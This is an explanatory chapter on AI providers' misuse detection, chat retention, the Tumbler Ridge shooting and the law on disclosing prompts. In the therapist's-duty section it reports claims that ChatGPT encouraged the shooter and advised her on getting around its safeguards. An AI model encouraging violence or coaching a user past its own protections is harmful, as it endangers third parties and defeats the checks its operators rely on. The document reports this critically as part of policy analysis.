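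Searching for a known actor intrudes on the fewest innocent people. OpenAI found SweetSpecter's accounts by searching for the servers behind the group's emails, so it had little need to look at anyone else's chats. But somebody has to supply the lead, and the provider can only search records it kept.

### Why most flagged users could be innocent

Even an excellent classifier can flag far more innocent people than operators. Suppose that 1,000 of an assistant's 100 million users are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

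| | Malicious users | Innocent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,999 | 100,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Only about 1% of the flagged users are malicious. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one person, but there are so many innocent users that it flags far more of them than malicious ones.

If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged account, the reviews would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. A large company could afford that once, but if the classifier produced as many new flags every week, the company would need almost 500 reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

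Automatically reporting every flagged user to the police would be much worse. About 99 of every 100 reports would name an innocent person, and officers would have to search 100,000 reports to find fewer than 1,000 real suspects. Even an automatic ban would be hard to defend with so many false positives.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of innocent users whose conversations reviewers read. Suppose the provider tests every flagged account against a different kind of evidence, such as shared infrastructure, and this check still flags 99% of the malicious users but only 1% of the innocent ones. About 980 malicious and 1,000 innocent users would remain, so nearly half of the people whose conversations a reviewer opened would be malicious. This only works if the two checks make different mistakes. A journalist who writes about terrorism could be flagged by both checks if both look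 for alarming words.

The example also shows that a provider should try to improve its classifier mainly by reducing false flags. Catching every malicious user would add only ten people to those caught, while halving the rate of false flags would spare about 50,000 people.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 100,000 of the users were malicious, about half of the flagged accounts would be malicious too. A classifier for a rare danger, such as research on biological weapons, therefore needs much more human checking than one for common spam.

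### How long providers keep conversations

For its consumer products, Anthropic's retention periods depend on what the user allows and whether the safeguards react:

- When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.
- If the user allows training on their chats, Anthropic (2025) keeps them for up to five years.
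- If its classifiers flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

The last rule makes the base-rate problem worse. If a classifier mistook a résumé for part of an effort to track someone, the résumé could stay on Anthropic's servers for two years.

OpenAI has usually deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days of the user deleting them, and kept business customers' prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Both practices have exceptions, such as legal obligations. In 2025, Google said in its privacy notice for the Gemini app that human reviewers read some chats, and that it could keep copies of those for up to three years after disconnecting them from the user's account, even if the user deleted the chat.

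The companies have given some business customers a much stronger promise, zero data retention. In 2026, they began to disagree about whether it was safe to offer this with their strongest models.

### The argument over zero data retention

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its most capable models, now the Fable and Mythos classes, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them when, for example, an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access.

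Thirty days is a sensible retention period for many investigations. It would have covered the police-linked user's plan against Takaichi and the status report two weeks later. It would have been less useful for investigating the toxin researcher, who wrote progress reports every quarter. But the rule applies only to the models with the most potential for misuse. Apart from one case of copying, the misuse in Anthropic's September report took place on other models, which eligible customers can still use without retention.

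OpenAI took the opposite position in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep zero retention for its most advanced models, except for images of child abuse. It also announced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the data can stay on the customer's own infrastructure while OpenAI receives only a narrow warning signal. However, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

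Anthropic then moved in the same direction. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that required retention. In September, Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that business customers could store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts once the system was ready. Automated systems would look for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, so no one at Anthropic would need to read the conversations. Until then, some customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

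This arrangement should work well when a bank's employee misuses Claude or a hacker steals the bank's credentials, because the bank will want to stop them. It is much less useful when the customer is the operator, or a reseller that earns money from one. The chikungunya scientists kept reaching Claude through companies with zero retention, and a warning sent to such a company might have gone no further. Under OpenAI's version, OpenAI at least learns that something is wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would get a copy of the warnings, though its ordinary classifiers and enforcement still apply.

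Neither system would give the provider much threat intelligence. A warning signal can show that an account is probably attacking someone, but it won't include the letterhead or target list that shows who is behind the attack. Giving up that information to protect a bank's records is reasonable, as long as the provider checks who its customers are.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention. A person who asks a chatbot about a frightening diagnosis may therefore have weaker privacy protection than a bank that uses it to summarise meetings.

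### The case against storing and reading chats

People tell assistants about illnesses, debts, affairs and legal trouble, often in more detail than they would give a search engine. In Anthropic's test, about one raw conversation in ten contained information that could identify a person or a small group. Someone who shares such details may know that the company can read them but not expect an employee to do so.

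Innocent people can also look a lot like operators. A journalist investigating the campaign against Takaichi would ask an assistant to translate the same hashtags and explain the same posts. A researcher studying how China monitors Uyghurs might upload a list of names. An Iranian dissident has to use a VPN to reach Claude, as the Iranian propaganda offices did, and breaks the same rule by connecting. These people would lose more than most if somebody misread their conversations, and they could face much worse than a ban if a hostile government obtained those conversations.

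A provider may also lose control of what it stores. In the copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, though none of the users was accused of anything. The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

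Hackers and careless engineers are another danger. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories was open to anyone on the internet.

A company can also fail and sell its data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. In June, 27 US states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it from selling customers' genetic data without their consent. A month later, TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, had acquired the data. Stored chats could be sold in the same way, to an owner that the people who confided in the assistant did not choose.

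Providers mainly reply that they strictly control who reads conversations. Anthropic's access log and small group of reviewers protect well against a nosy employee, but only partly against a hacker and not at all against a court order or a bankruptcy sale. Deleting conversations quickly helps with all of these. Encryption keys held by the customer also help, but mainly businesses have them.

Providers also argue that they can't protect people from operators without looking at conversations, and the cases support this. Anthropic could warn victims of the November 2025 espionage campaign because it could see whom the hackers were attacking, and the victims' privacy was also at risk. This argument supports reading an account when there is good evidence against it, and storing conversations long enough to find such accounts, but it is a weak reason to keep an ordinary person's chats for years.

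### Does monitoring change what people ask?

Nobody seems to have measured whether people ask chatbots different questions when they think someone is reading their conversations. The best evidence comes from other services. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in a 2016 study that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Reading these articles is legal, so the drop suggests that surveillance discouraged innocent curiosity.

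The effect on chatbot users could be larger, because they type whole stories instead of a title. It could be smaller, since people have kept using assistants despite years of publicity about how companies use their data. The businesses that hesitated over Anthropic's 30-day rule did react to monitoring, but unlike most people, they have lawyers who read the terms.

A provider could find out more by clearly telling a random group of users, before they start, when staff may read their chats. It could then use Clio to compare the broad topics this group raises with those other users raise, without anyone reading the conversations.

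### A reasonable compromise

Software should do most of the reading, and the provider should delete ordinary conversations within weeks. A person should review an account's conversations only when a classifier flag has some independent support, or when the possible harm is so serious that waiting for more evidence would be reckless. The reviewer should start with the flagged exchange and read further only if it still looks suspicious. If the flagged text turns out to be a job seeker's résumé, the provider should delete it on the normal schedule instead of keeping it for two years.

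Providers should also publish how many users' conversations their staff open each year and how many of those users had broken the rules. Anthropic already publishes how many bans people appeal and how many it reverses, but those figures leave out everyone whose conversations an employee read before deciding nothing was wrong.

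## The Tumbler Ridge account and the decision whether to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company's reviewers read them. The user was a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in northern British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

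OpenAI found this account without needing a better classifier. Its staff could read the conversations and had to decide whether to tell anyone about them.

### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

The reviewers had to judge whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices Tumbler Ridge. In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

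It is less clear who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated it. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that victims' families, who are suing OpenAI, claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges in its own lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled the safety team. No court has ruled on these claims, and O'Leary doesn't say in the letter who made the final decision.

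The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared that account with the police. In this case the ban achieved very little, and OpenAI lost track of a user it had worried about.

A report in June might not have prevented the attack. Police already knew the shooter from several visits to the home over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. They had also once seized firearms there and later returned them to their lawful owner. The planning may also have come later. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that he and the shooter discussed preparations on the messaging service Discord starting in November 2025, five months after the ban.

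Still, the messages might have meant more to the police, who knew there had been guns in the house, than to OpenAI's reviewers, who saw a stranger writing about violence. A relative told the Globe and Mail that the seized guns were returned about a month before the shooting. If that is right, officials could have had a report from OpenAI on file when they decided to return them. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon, but a court filing in November claims that it had seized and returned it, so it is disputed whether a report would have mattered.

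### A more flexible threshold

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today.

OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine the criteria "several months" before the letter, so the work apparently began before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force by the end of 2025, reviewing the accounts banned earlier that year could have led to a police report before the shooting. A provider that lowers its threshold should review the cases that narrowly missed the old one.

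OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation. They dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

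So OpenAI no longer needs evidence of planning, but the danger must still be imminent. Imminence is a poor test of whether to report someone, since the Tumbler Ridge attack came almost eight months after the ban, but it is much more useful for deciding how fast to report them. The Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar problem in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a man had told a psychiatrist his detailed plan to kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court held that public safety could override lawyer-client confidentiality if the danger was clear, serious and imminent, but added that a threat could be urgent even if it would be carried out some time in the future. OpenAI may now read "imminent" in the same way, but it hasn't said so.

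Anthropic's and Google's statements about reporting users are more general. Google's privacy policy lets it disclose personal data to protect public safety where the law permits, and Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Users can't tell from either statement what would trigger a report.

Published figures don't show how often OpenAI reports violent users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives these counts for January to June 2026:

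- 620 government requests for data other than conversations;
- 146 requests for the content of conversations;
- 28 emergency requests;
- 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation.

In the first three, a government contacted OpenAI. In the previous six months, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. The child-safety reports, about 700 a day, are the only ones listed that OpenAI initiated, and US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. The page doesn't include the number of users OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative because it feared violence, so nobody outside the company can tell how many referrals the new threshold has led to.

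### What Canada has done

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers called OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and said they would legislate if the company did not change its protocols, The Logic reported. A government representative later told the Senate of Canada that the ministers' demands included a direct point of contact with the RCMP and referrals to local support services for people in distress. OpenAI agreed to both in its letter, and promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the changes "cold comfort", according to The Logic. DW reported that Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and that Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

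Canadian experts disagreed about whether a planned law on harmful online content should cover AI chatbots. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged the government to include them. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) argued that the law was the wrong instrument. Earlier versions had dealt mainly with social media, and The Logic pointed out that covering chatbots would bring in much more intimate material.

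In June, the government introduced Bill C-34, which Geist calls its third attempt at such legislation. The bill would regulate AI chatbot companies. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, objected that the bill would not require these companies to report violent content to the police. The B.C. government (2026) said it would keep insisting on "clear, enforceable expectations" for reporting credible threats. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that in September, Sharma also asked for a change to Canada's criminal law to hold AI to account.

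A law requiring companies to report dangerous users would be hard to write well, because a person has to interpret a threat, whereas software can match a known illegal image against a database. If the law punished companies for failing to report a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one, they would report almost everything and leave the police to sort through the reports. A better law would require a trained person to review each case first and protect a company that made a careful decision not to report.

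OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits in California. Thirty came in September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI filed its first motions to dismiss that month (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In November, it argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police.

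OpenAI also fought to keep the shooter's conversations secret. When British Columbia filed its own suit, Sharma told reporters that OpenAI had refused to give the conversations to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of them released on December 8 (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). She allowed narrow redactions, including for material on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest.

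The logs should help outsiders judge whether the reviewers missed something obvious in June, provided it is clear which messages they had seen by then. The release will also make a troubled teenager's conversations public. That seems justified here, given eight deaths and how much the press has already printed, but it shows users that a court can limit any promise of confidentiality OpenAI makes.

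### The therapist's duty to protect

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI should have had the same duty as a psychotherapist, because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. His filing relies on a California precedent, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

In 1969, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

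OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That argument may well win in court, but the practical differences between OpenAI and a therapist matter more in deciding what providers should do. A therapist knows the patient's name and history, can ask what they meant by a remark, and can see them again next week. OpenAI's reviewers had an account and its text, and when they became worried, they ended the relationship. A therapist also has dozens of patients, while OpenAI has more than a billion users. With that many users, even an excellent classifier would flag mostly innocent ones, as the invented example in the previous section showed.

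The duty is also clearest when there is someone to warn. California's later statute applies when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If a user describes violence without naming a place or person, a provider can tell only the police, and *Tarasoff* shows that telling them isn't always enough.

The case against OpenAI is in one respect stronger than the case against a therapist. Therapists don't help patients prepare attacks, but Mother Jones reported this fall, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooter and advised her on getting around its safeguards. Corley wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's responsibility would depend on what ChatGPT told the shooter as well as on what the company failed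 to tell the police.

Altman has also argued that conversations with an AI deserve something like the confidentiality of therapy. A provider that claims this confidentiality would find it hard to justify rejecting every version of a therapist's duty to protect.

### Should providers report more people?

The best reason to lower the threshold is that perhaps nobody else will tell the police. A 2002 study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 American school attacks and found that in 81% of them, at least one other person, usually a friend or classmate, knew the attacker was thinking about or planning an attack. In the Tumbler Ridge case, prosecutors allege that the man in Washington state tried to talk the shooter out of the attack but never contacted the police. A provider has no friendship to protect, and it may be the only one some users tell.

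A needless police visit is a much smaller harm than a murder, but there could be a great many of them, because novelists, gamers and furious teenagers all write about killing people. Some visits would also do serious damage, because armed officers at the door can make a mental health crisis worse.

OpenAI tries to avoid this by treating threats to others differently from self-harm, which it does not automatically refer to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. But some people are both suicidal and violent, as the FBI's complaint describes the Tumbler Ridge shooter, so a lower threshold for reporting threats of violence would also send the police to some people who are mainly a danger to themselves.

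A provider could sometimes tell a relative instead of the police. OpenAI may notify parents if it detects acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs, though it introduced this feature only after banning the shooter's first account. Telling a relative is gentler, but it is a bad option when the family may be the target.

People may also stop confiding in assistants if they fear being reported. Griffin Edwards, an economist, compared US states with and without mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists, and estimated in 2014 that the laws increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided patients who had them. This is one study of one kind of law, and states differ in many other ways, but it gives good reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives. Silence might do less harm with chatbots, since losing a conversation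 with a good therapist is worse than losing one with a program that might encourage violence, but some users would still miss a suggestion to call a crisis line.

Providers should not use the same threshold for reporting users to the police in every country. When a government asks for data, OpenAI (2026) requires a valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It says only that it notifies "law enforcement" when it makes a referral unprompted. Suppose a man in a dictatorship tells ChatGPT that he wants to kill the officer who tortured his brother. He may be planning a murder or just grieving, and a report could get him tortured as well. A provider should weigh what the police are likely to do with a report, even though governments will resent being judged this way.

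OpenAI was right to lower its threshold for telling the police, where the police are trustworthy. A credible threat of serious violence should be enough, even if the person hasn't given a date for the attack. The provider should send only what the police need to find and assess the person, preferably to a unit trained in threat assessment. It should also ask the police what happened next, and publish how many reports it made and how many the police considered justified. If the police considered almost none of them justified, the threshold is too low.

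### When the danger comes from an organisation

Most operators in this reference work for organisations, and the local police are often the wrong people to tell:

| Situation | Who is at risk | How urgent it is | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person describes a plan to attack a school | Students, staff and perhaps family | Unknown, possibly hours | Local police |
| A scam network | Hundreds of victims, and perhaps its own workers | People lose money every day | Banks, platforms and police in several countries |
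| Hackers inside a company's network | The company and its customers | Hours to weeks | The company's security staff |
| A state office that harasses dissidents abroad | Dissidents and their relatives | Usually months, but it can escalate suddenly | Authorities where the targets live |

A provider also needs different evidence for a lone attacker than for hackers or scammers. It can protect people from hackers or scammers without identifying them, by warning victims and sharing indicators. But a report about a lone attacker is nearly useless if the police can't find them. Besides the messages that show the danger, officers may need a phone number, network address or payment record to find the right house. If the user hides behind a VPN and a false name, it could be impossible to stop them even if they disclose their full plan.

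Providers also have more time to investigate most organisations. OpenAI could spend several weeks learning about the police-linked user's propaganda because the campaign against Takaichi was reaching almost nobody. It could not have justified waiting that long if the user had described a plan to kill her.

That user's case also shows how reporting someone to the police where they live can go wrong. OpenAI believed that Chinese law enforcement was behind the campaign against dissidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), so a report to the Chinese police would have told the people responsible that OpenAI was watching them. The same problem arises in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service.

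It is better to tell the authority that can protect the people in danger. With a school shooter, that is usually the local police. But when a Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the people at risk were in Canada, so the RCMP was the obvious force to tell. Likewise, American authorities could help the dissident whom Chinese operators had warned while posing as US immigration officials.

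This approach fails when the targets live under the government that threatens them. The police-linked user described officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. OpenAI could not safely report that to any Chinese authority, and even a private warning to the relatives might bring the officers back. OpenAI could warn the critic, if it could reach them securely, and publish what it knew without details that would identify the family.

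## What the law allows providers to read, keep and hand over

Suppose a user in Germany asks an American company's assistant to improve the wording of a plan to harass a dissident who lives in Chicago. The pasted plan gives her address, names her political contacts and links to a fake login page meant to steal her email password. It also calls for two men to wait outside her home every evening in March "until she gets the message". The provider's classifier flags the prompt, and a reviewer reads it.

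Both American and EU law would apply to this invented example, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that serve European users through Irish subsidiaries. American law leaves a provider fairly free to read and keep the prompt and mainly restricts who else may have it, while EU law requires a justification for every step.

### Reading the prompt

The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept communications, with broad exceptions. One covers anyone who takes part in the communication or has a participant's consent. A prompt has to reach the provider's computers to get an answer, so the provider is arguably a participant, and its terms normally tell users about safety reviews. Another exception, in the U.S. Code (2023), lets a provider's staff intercept and use communications when necessary to run the service or protect the company's "rights or property".

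Companies that carry voice communications for the public may not monitor them at random, except for quality checks. That limit doesn't cover typed prompts, but it might cover spoken ones.

Once the provider has stored the prompt, a second statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, matters more. It punishes people who break into stored messages but exempts the company that runs the service. Federal law therefore almost certainly lets the provider read the German user's plan.

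Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, a company needs a legal basis for anything it does with personal data, including scanning it with software. For safety reviews, the obvious basis is "legitimate interests". The provider must have a lawful interest, such as keeping criminals off its service, and must need the data for that purpose, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest. Using a classifier to flag a few chats for human review has a good chance of passing this test, while letting staff browse chats at random would probably fail it.

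Processing data about the dissident's politics is harder to justify. The GDPR bans processing data that reveals someone's political opinions, religion or health unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. Data that a person has clearly made public is exempt, which may cover the dissident's speeches but not her private contacts. A separate rule lets companies process data about criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises it, and lawyers disagree about whether a mere suspicion counts.

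Read literally, these rules would make almost any misuse filter illegal, because people constantly write about their health and politics. Courts will probably avoid that result, but no ruling yet clearly protects a provider that filters for misuse.

### Keeping it

No general federal law in the United States limits how long a provider may keep a prompt. Some rules require a provider to keep data longer than it otherwise would. For example, police can require it to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for a warrant.

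A civil court can also order a provider to hand over stored chats, as one did in the publishers' copyright case against OpenAI. OpenAI had offered only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the National Law Review reports that the judge ordered it to produce the whole sample, reasoning that even seemingly irrelevant conversations were necessary for a complete analysis.

The GDPR doesn't set a number of days either, but it lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. A company can easily defend keeping the German user's plan for two years, but it would be very hard to defend keeping a résumé that long if a classifier had flagged it by mistake.

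Providers must also tell people how they use their data. This includes the dissident, because the GDPR protects people wherever they live if a company's European office is responsible for the processing. A company that gets a person's data from someone else must normally inform that person within a month, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of the processing. A provider can reasonably claim disproportionate effort for the many people whom users mention in passing, but that claim is weak for a woman whose address appears in a harassment plan.

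### Does a 1986 law cover chatbots?

The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may do with a prompt after receiving it. The Act generally stops two kinds of company from giving the contents of customers' communications to anyone else. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, and the Act protects messages that the service holds in temporary or backup storage. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public. Congress was thinking of early email and of businesses that rented time on other companies' computers.

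*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that AI companies belong to at least one of these categories. Courts have accepted for more than 20 years that the data a person exchanges with a website is an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. If search terms can be protected contents, prompts and the model's answers should be too. An analysis published in Lawfare also counts AI prompts as contents.

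There are reasonable arguments on the other side:

- A saved chat isn't obviously in temporary storage or a backup.
- The Act protects data at a remote computing service only if the company may not access the data for purposes beyond storage and processing. A provider that trains its models on chats does exactly that. A California appeals court used similar reasoning about Snap and Meta in 2024, though the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision.
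- An "intended recipient" can consent to disclosure. If the provider is the recipient of every prompt, it could give itself permission.

The last argument would leave users with almost no protection, so a court should be reluctant to accept it. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a panel of privacy lawyers agreed in 2026 that many chatbots probably fall under the Act, but acknowledged that a court might decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

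The federal government seems to agree with Pfefferkorn. In 2025, an agent in Maine relied on the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn admits the agent may just have copied the usual wording.

If a court decided that chatbots fall outside the Act, the Act would no longer stop a provider from giving the German user's plan to almost anyone. A cautious provider will therefore assume that the Act applies.

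### Telling the police or the dissident

The Act allows voluntary disclosure in several situations. These are the most relevant exceptions in the statute, which FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* reproduces:

| Exception | What it allows | Does it cover the German user's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Disclosure that the user has agreed to | Perhaps, if the terms clearly mention reports to the police |
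| Protecting the service | Disclosure needed to protect the provider's rights or property | Doubtful, since the dissident is the one in danger |
| Emergency | Disclosure to US authorities if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay | Probably, if the men are due tonight and seem violent; less clearly if March is months away |
| Accidental discovery | Disclosure to the police of contents that the provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime | Doubtful, because the classifier was looking for such plans |
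| Child abuse | Reports to the national clearinghouse | No |

Apart from the mandatory child abuse reports, these exceptions only permit disclosure, so a provider that says nothing about the German user breaks none of these rules.

The emergency exception applies only to a danger that justifies disclosure "without delay", but OpenAI now reports some users who have given no date for an attack. OpenAI would be safer relying on consent when a threat may be months away. It is unclear how well that would work, because judges disagree about how specific a company's terms must be to count as consent.

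The exception also covers only American authorities. The provider could send the plan to the FBI, but it would need another exception to send it to the German police, or to the Canadian police in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

Even warning the dissident raises a legal problem. The emergency exception doesn't cover disclosures to private individuals, and the Act defines contents broadly enough to include any information about what a message means. Sending her the plan would be risky, and a detailed warning might be too. The provider could ask the FBI to warn her, or tell her to secure her email account without explaining what the user wrote. The user seems very unlikely to sue over such a warning, since they would have to identify themselves and admit to writing the plan.

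EU law may go further and require a report. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities of the EU country concerned. In the example, that would be Germany, where the suspect lives.

Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is open to argument. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. An assistant that saves chats and uploaded files does this, but it mainly generates answers, which users don't provide. On the most natural reading, the provider hosts the saved prompts but not the answers, so Article 18 would cover the plan if the provider thought the dissident was in physical danger. Classifying ChatGPT's search function as a search engine wouldn't settle whether Article 18 applies, because the article covers only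 hosting services.

The answer also matters for the GDPR. An explanatory note in the regulation describes reporting possible crimes as a legitimate interest. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't normally rely on an interest in helping the police unless the law obliges it to help, because this is unrelated to its business. The case concerned data that Meta collected about all its users, so a provider could argue that a report about one suspect is different. If Article 18 applies, the provider has a legal obligation and doesn't need that argument.

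### Sharing the link with other companies

American law restricts the sharing of telemetry much less than the sharing of contents. A provider such as OpenAI may give the German user's email and network addresses to any private company, including a competitor, without using one of the exceptions above. Sharing them with the FBI is harder. The provider can apparently give them to the German police under the same rule as for private companies, because the Act counts only American agencies as government.

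The fake login page was in the prompt, so it counts as contents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers the best legal protection for sharing it. The act shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government. The page's address should qualify, as MuddyWater's server address would have. The protection wouldn't cover the names of the dissident's contacts, because companies must remove personal information they know isn't directly related to the threat.

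The law covers attacks on computer systems, so it doesn't apply to most propaganda or intimidation. It probably didn't cover OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan tweets, though the legal risk of passing on such a tip seems small.

Even this limited protection is due to expire again on December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the law expired at the end of September 2025 and that Congress has since revived it only for short periods. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

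Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He thought the law's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, and wanted Congress to expand them to include attempts to copy a model through its answers.

In Europe, the provider needs a legal basis for sharing both the telemetry and the link. The GDPR expressly recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so sharing the link is fairly safe legally. Sending data to the United States requires a further justification. Many companies rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed.

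### When the police demand the prompt

The Stored Communications Act lets American investigators use a subpoena to get a user's name, payment details and connection times. They need a court order for more detailed records and generally need a warrant for the contents of recent communications. A 2018 amendment makes American providers comply even if they store the data abroad.

The Act's text lets investigators get some contents older than 180 days without a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held this unconstitutional for email, because people reasonably expect their messages to stay private even when a company stores them. Large technology companies have generally insisted on warrants since then.

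Prosecutors can cite an older line of cases. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches does not cover bank records or dialled phone numbers, because people voluntarily give this information to a company. If this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, applied to chatbots, the Constitution would not require a warrant for anyone's prompts.

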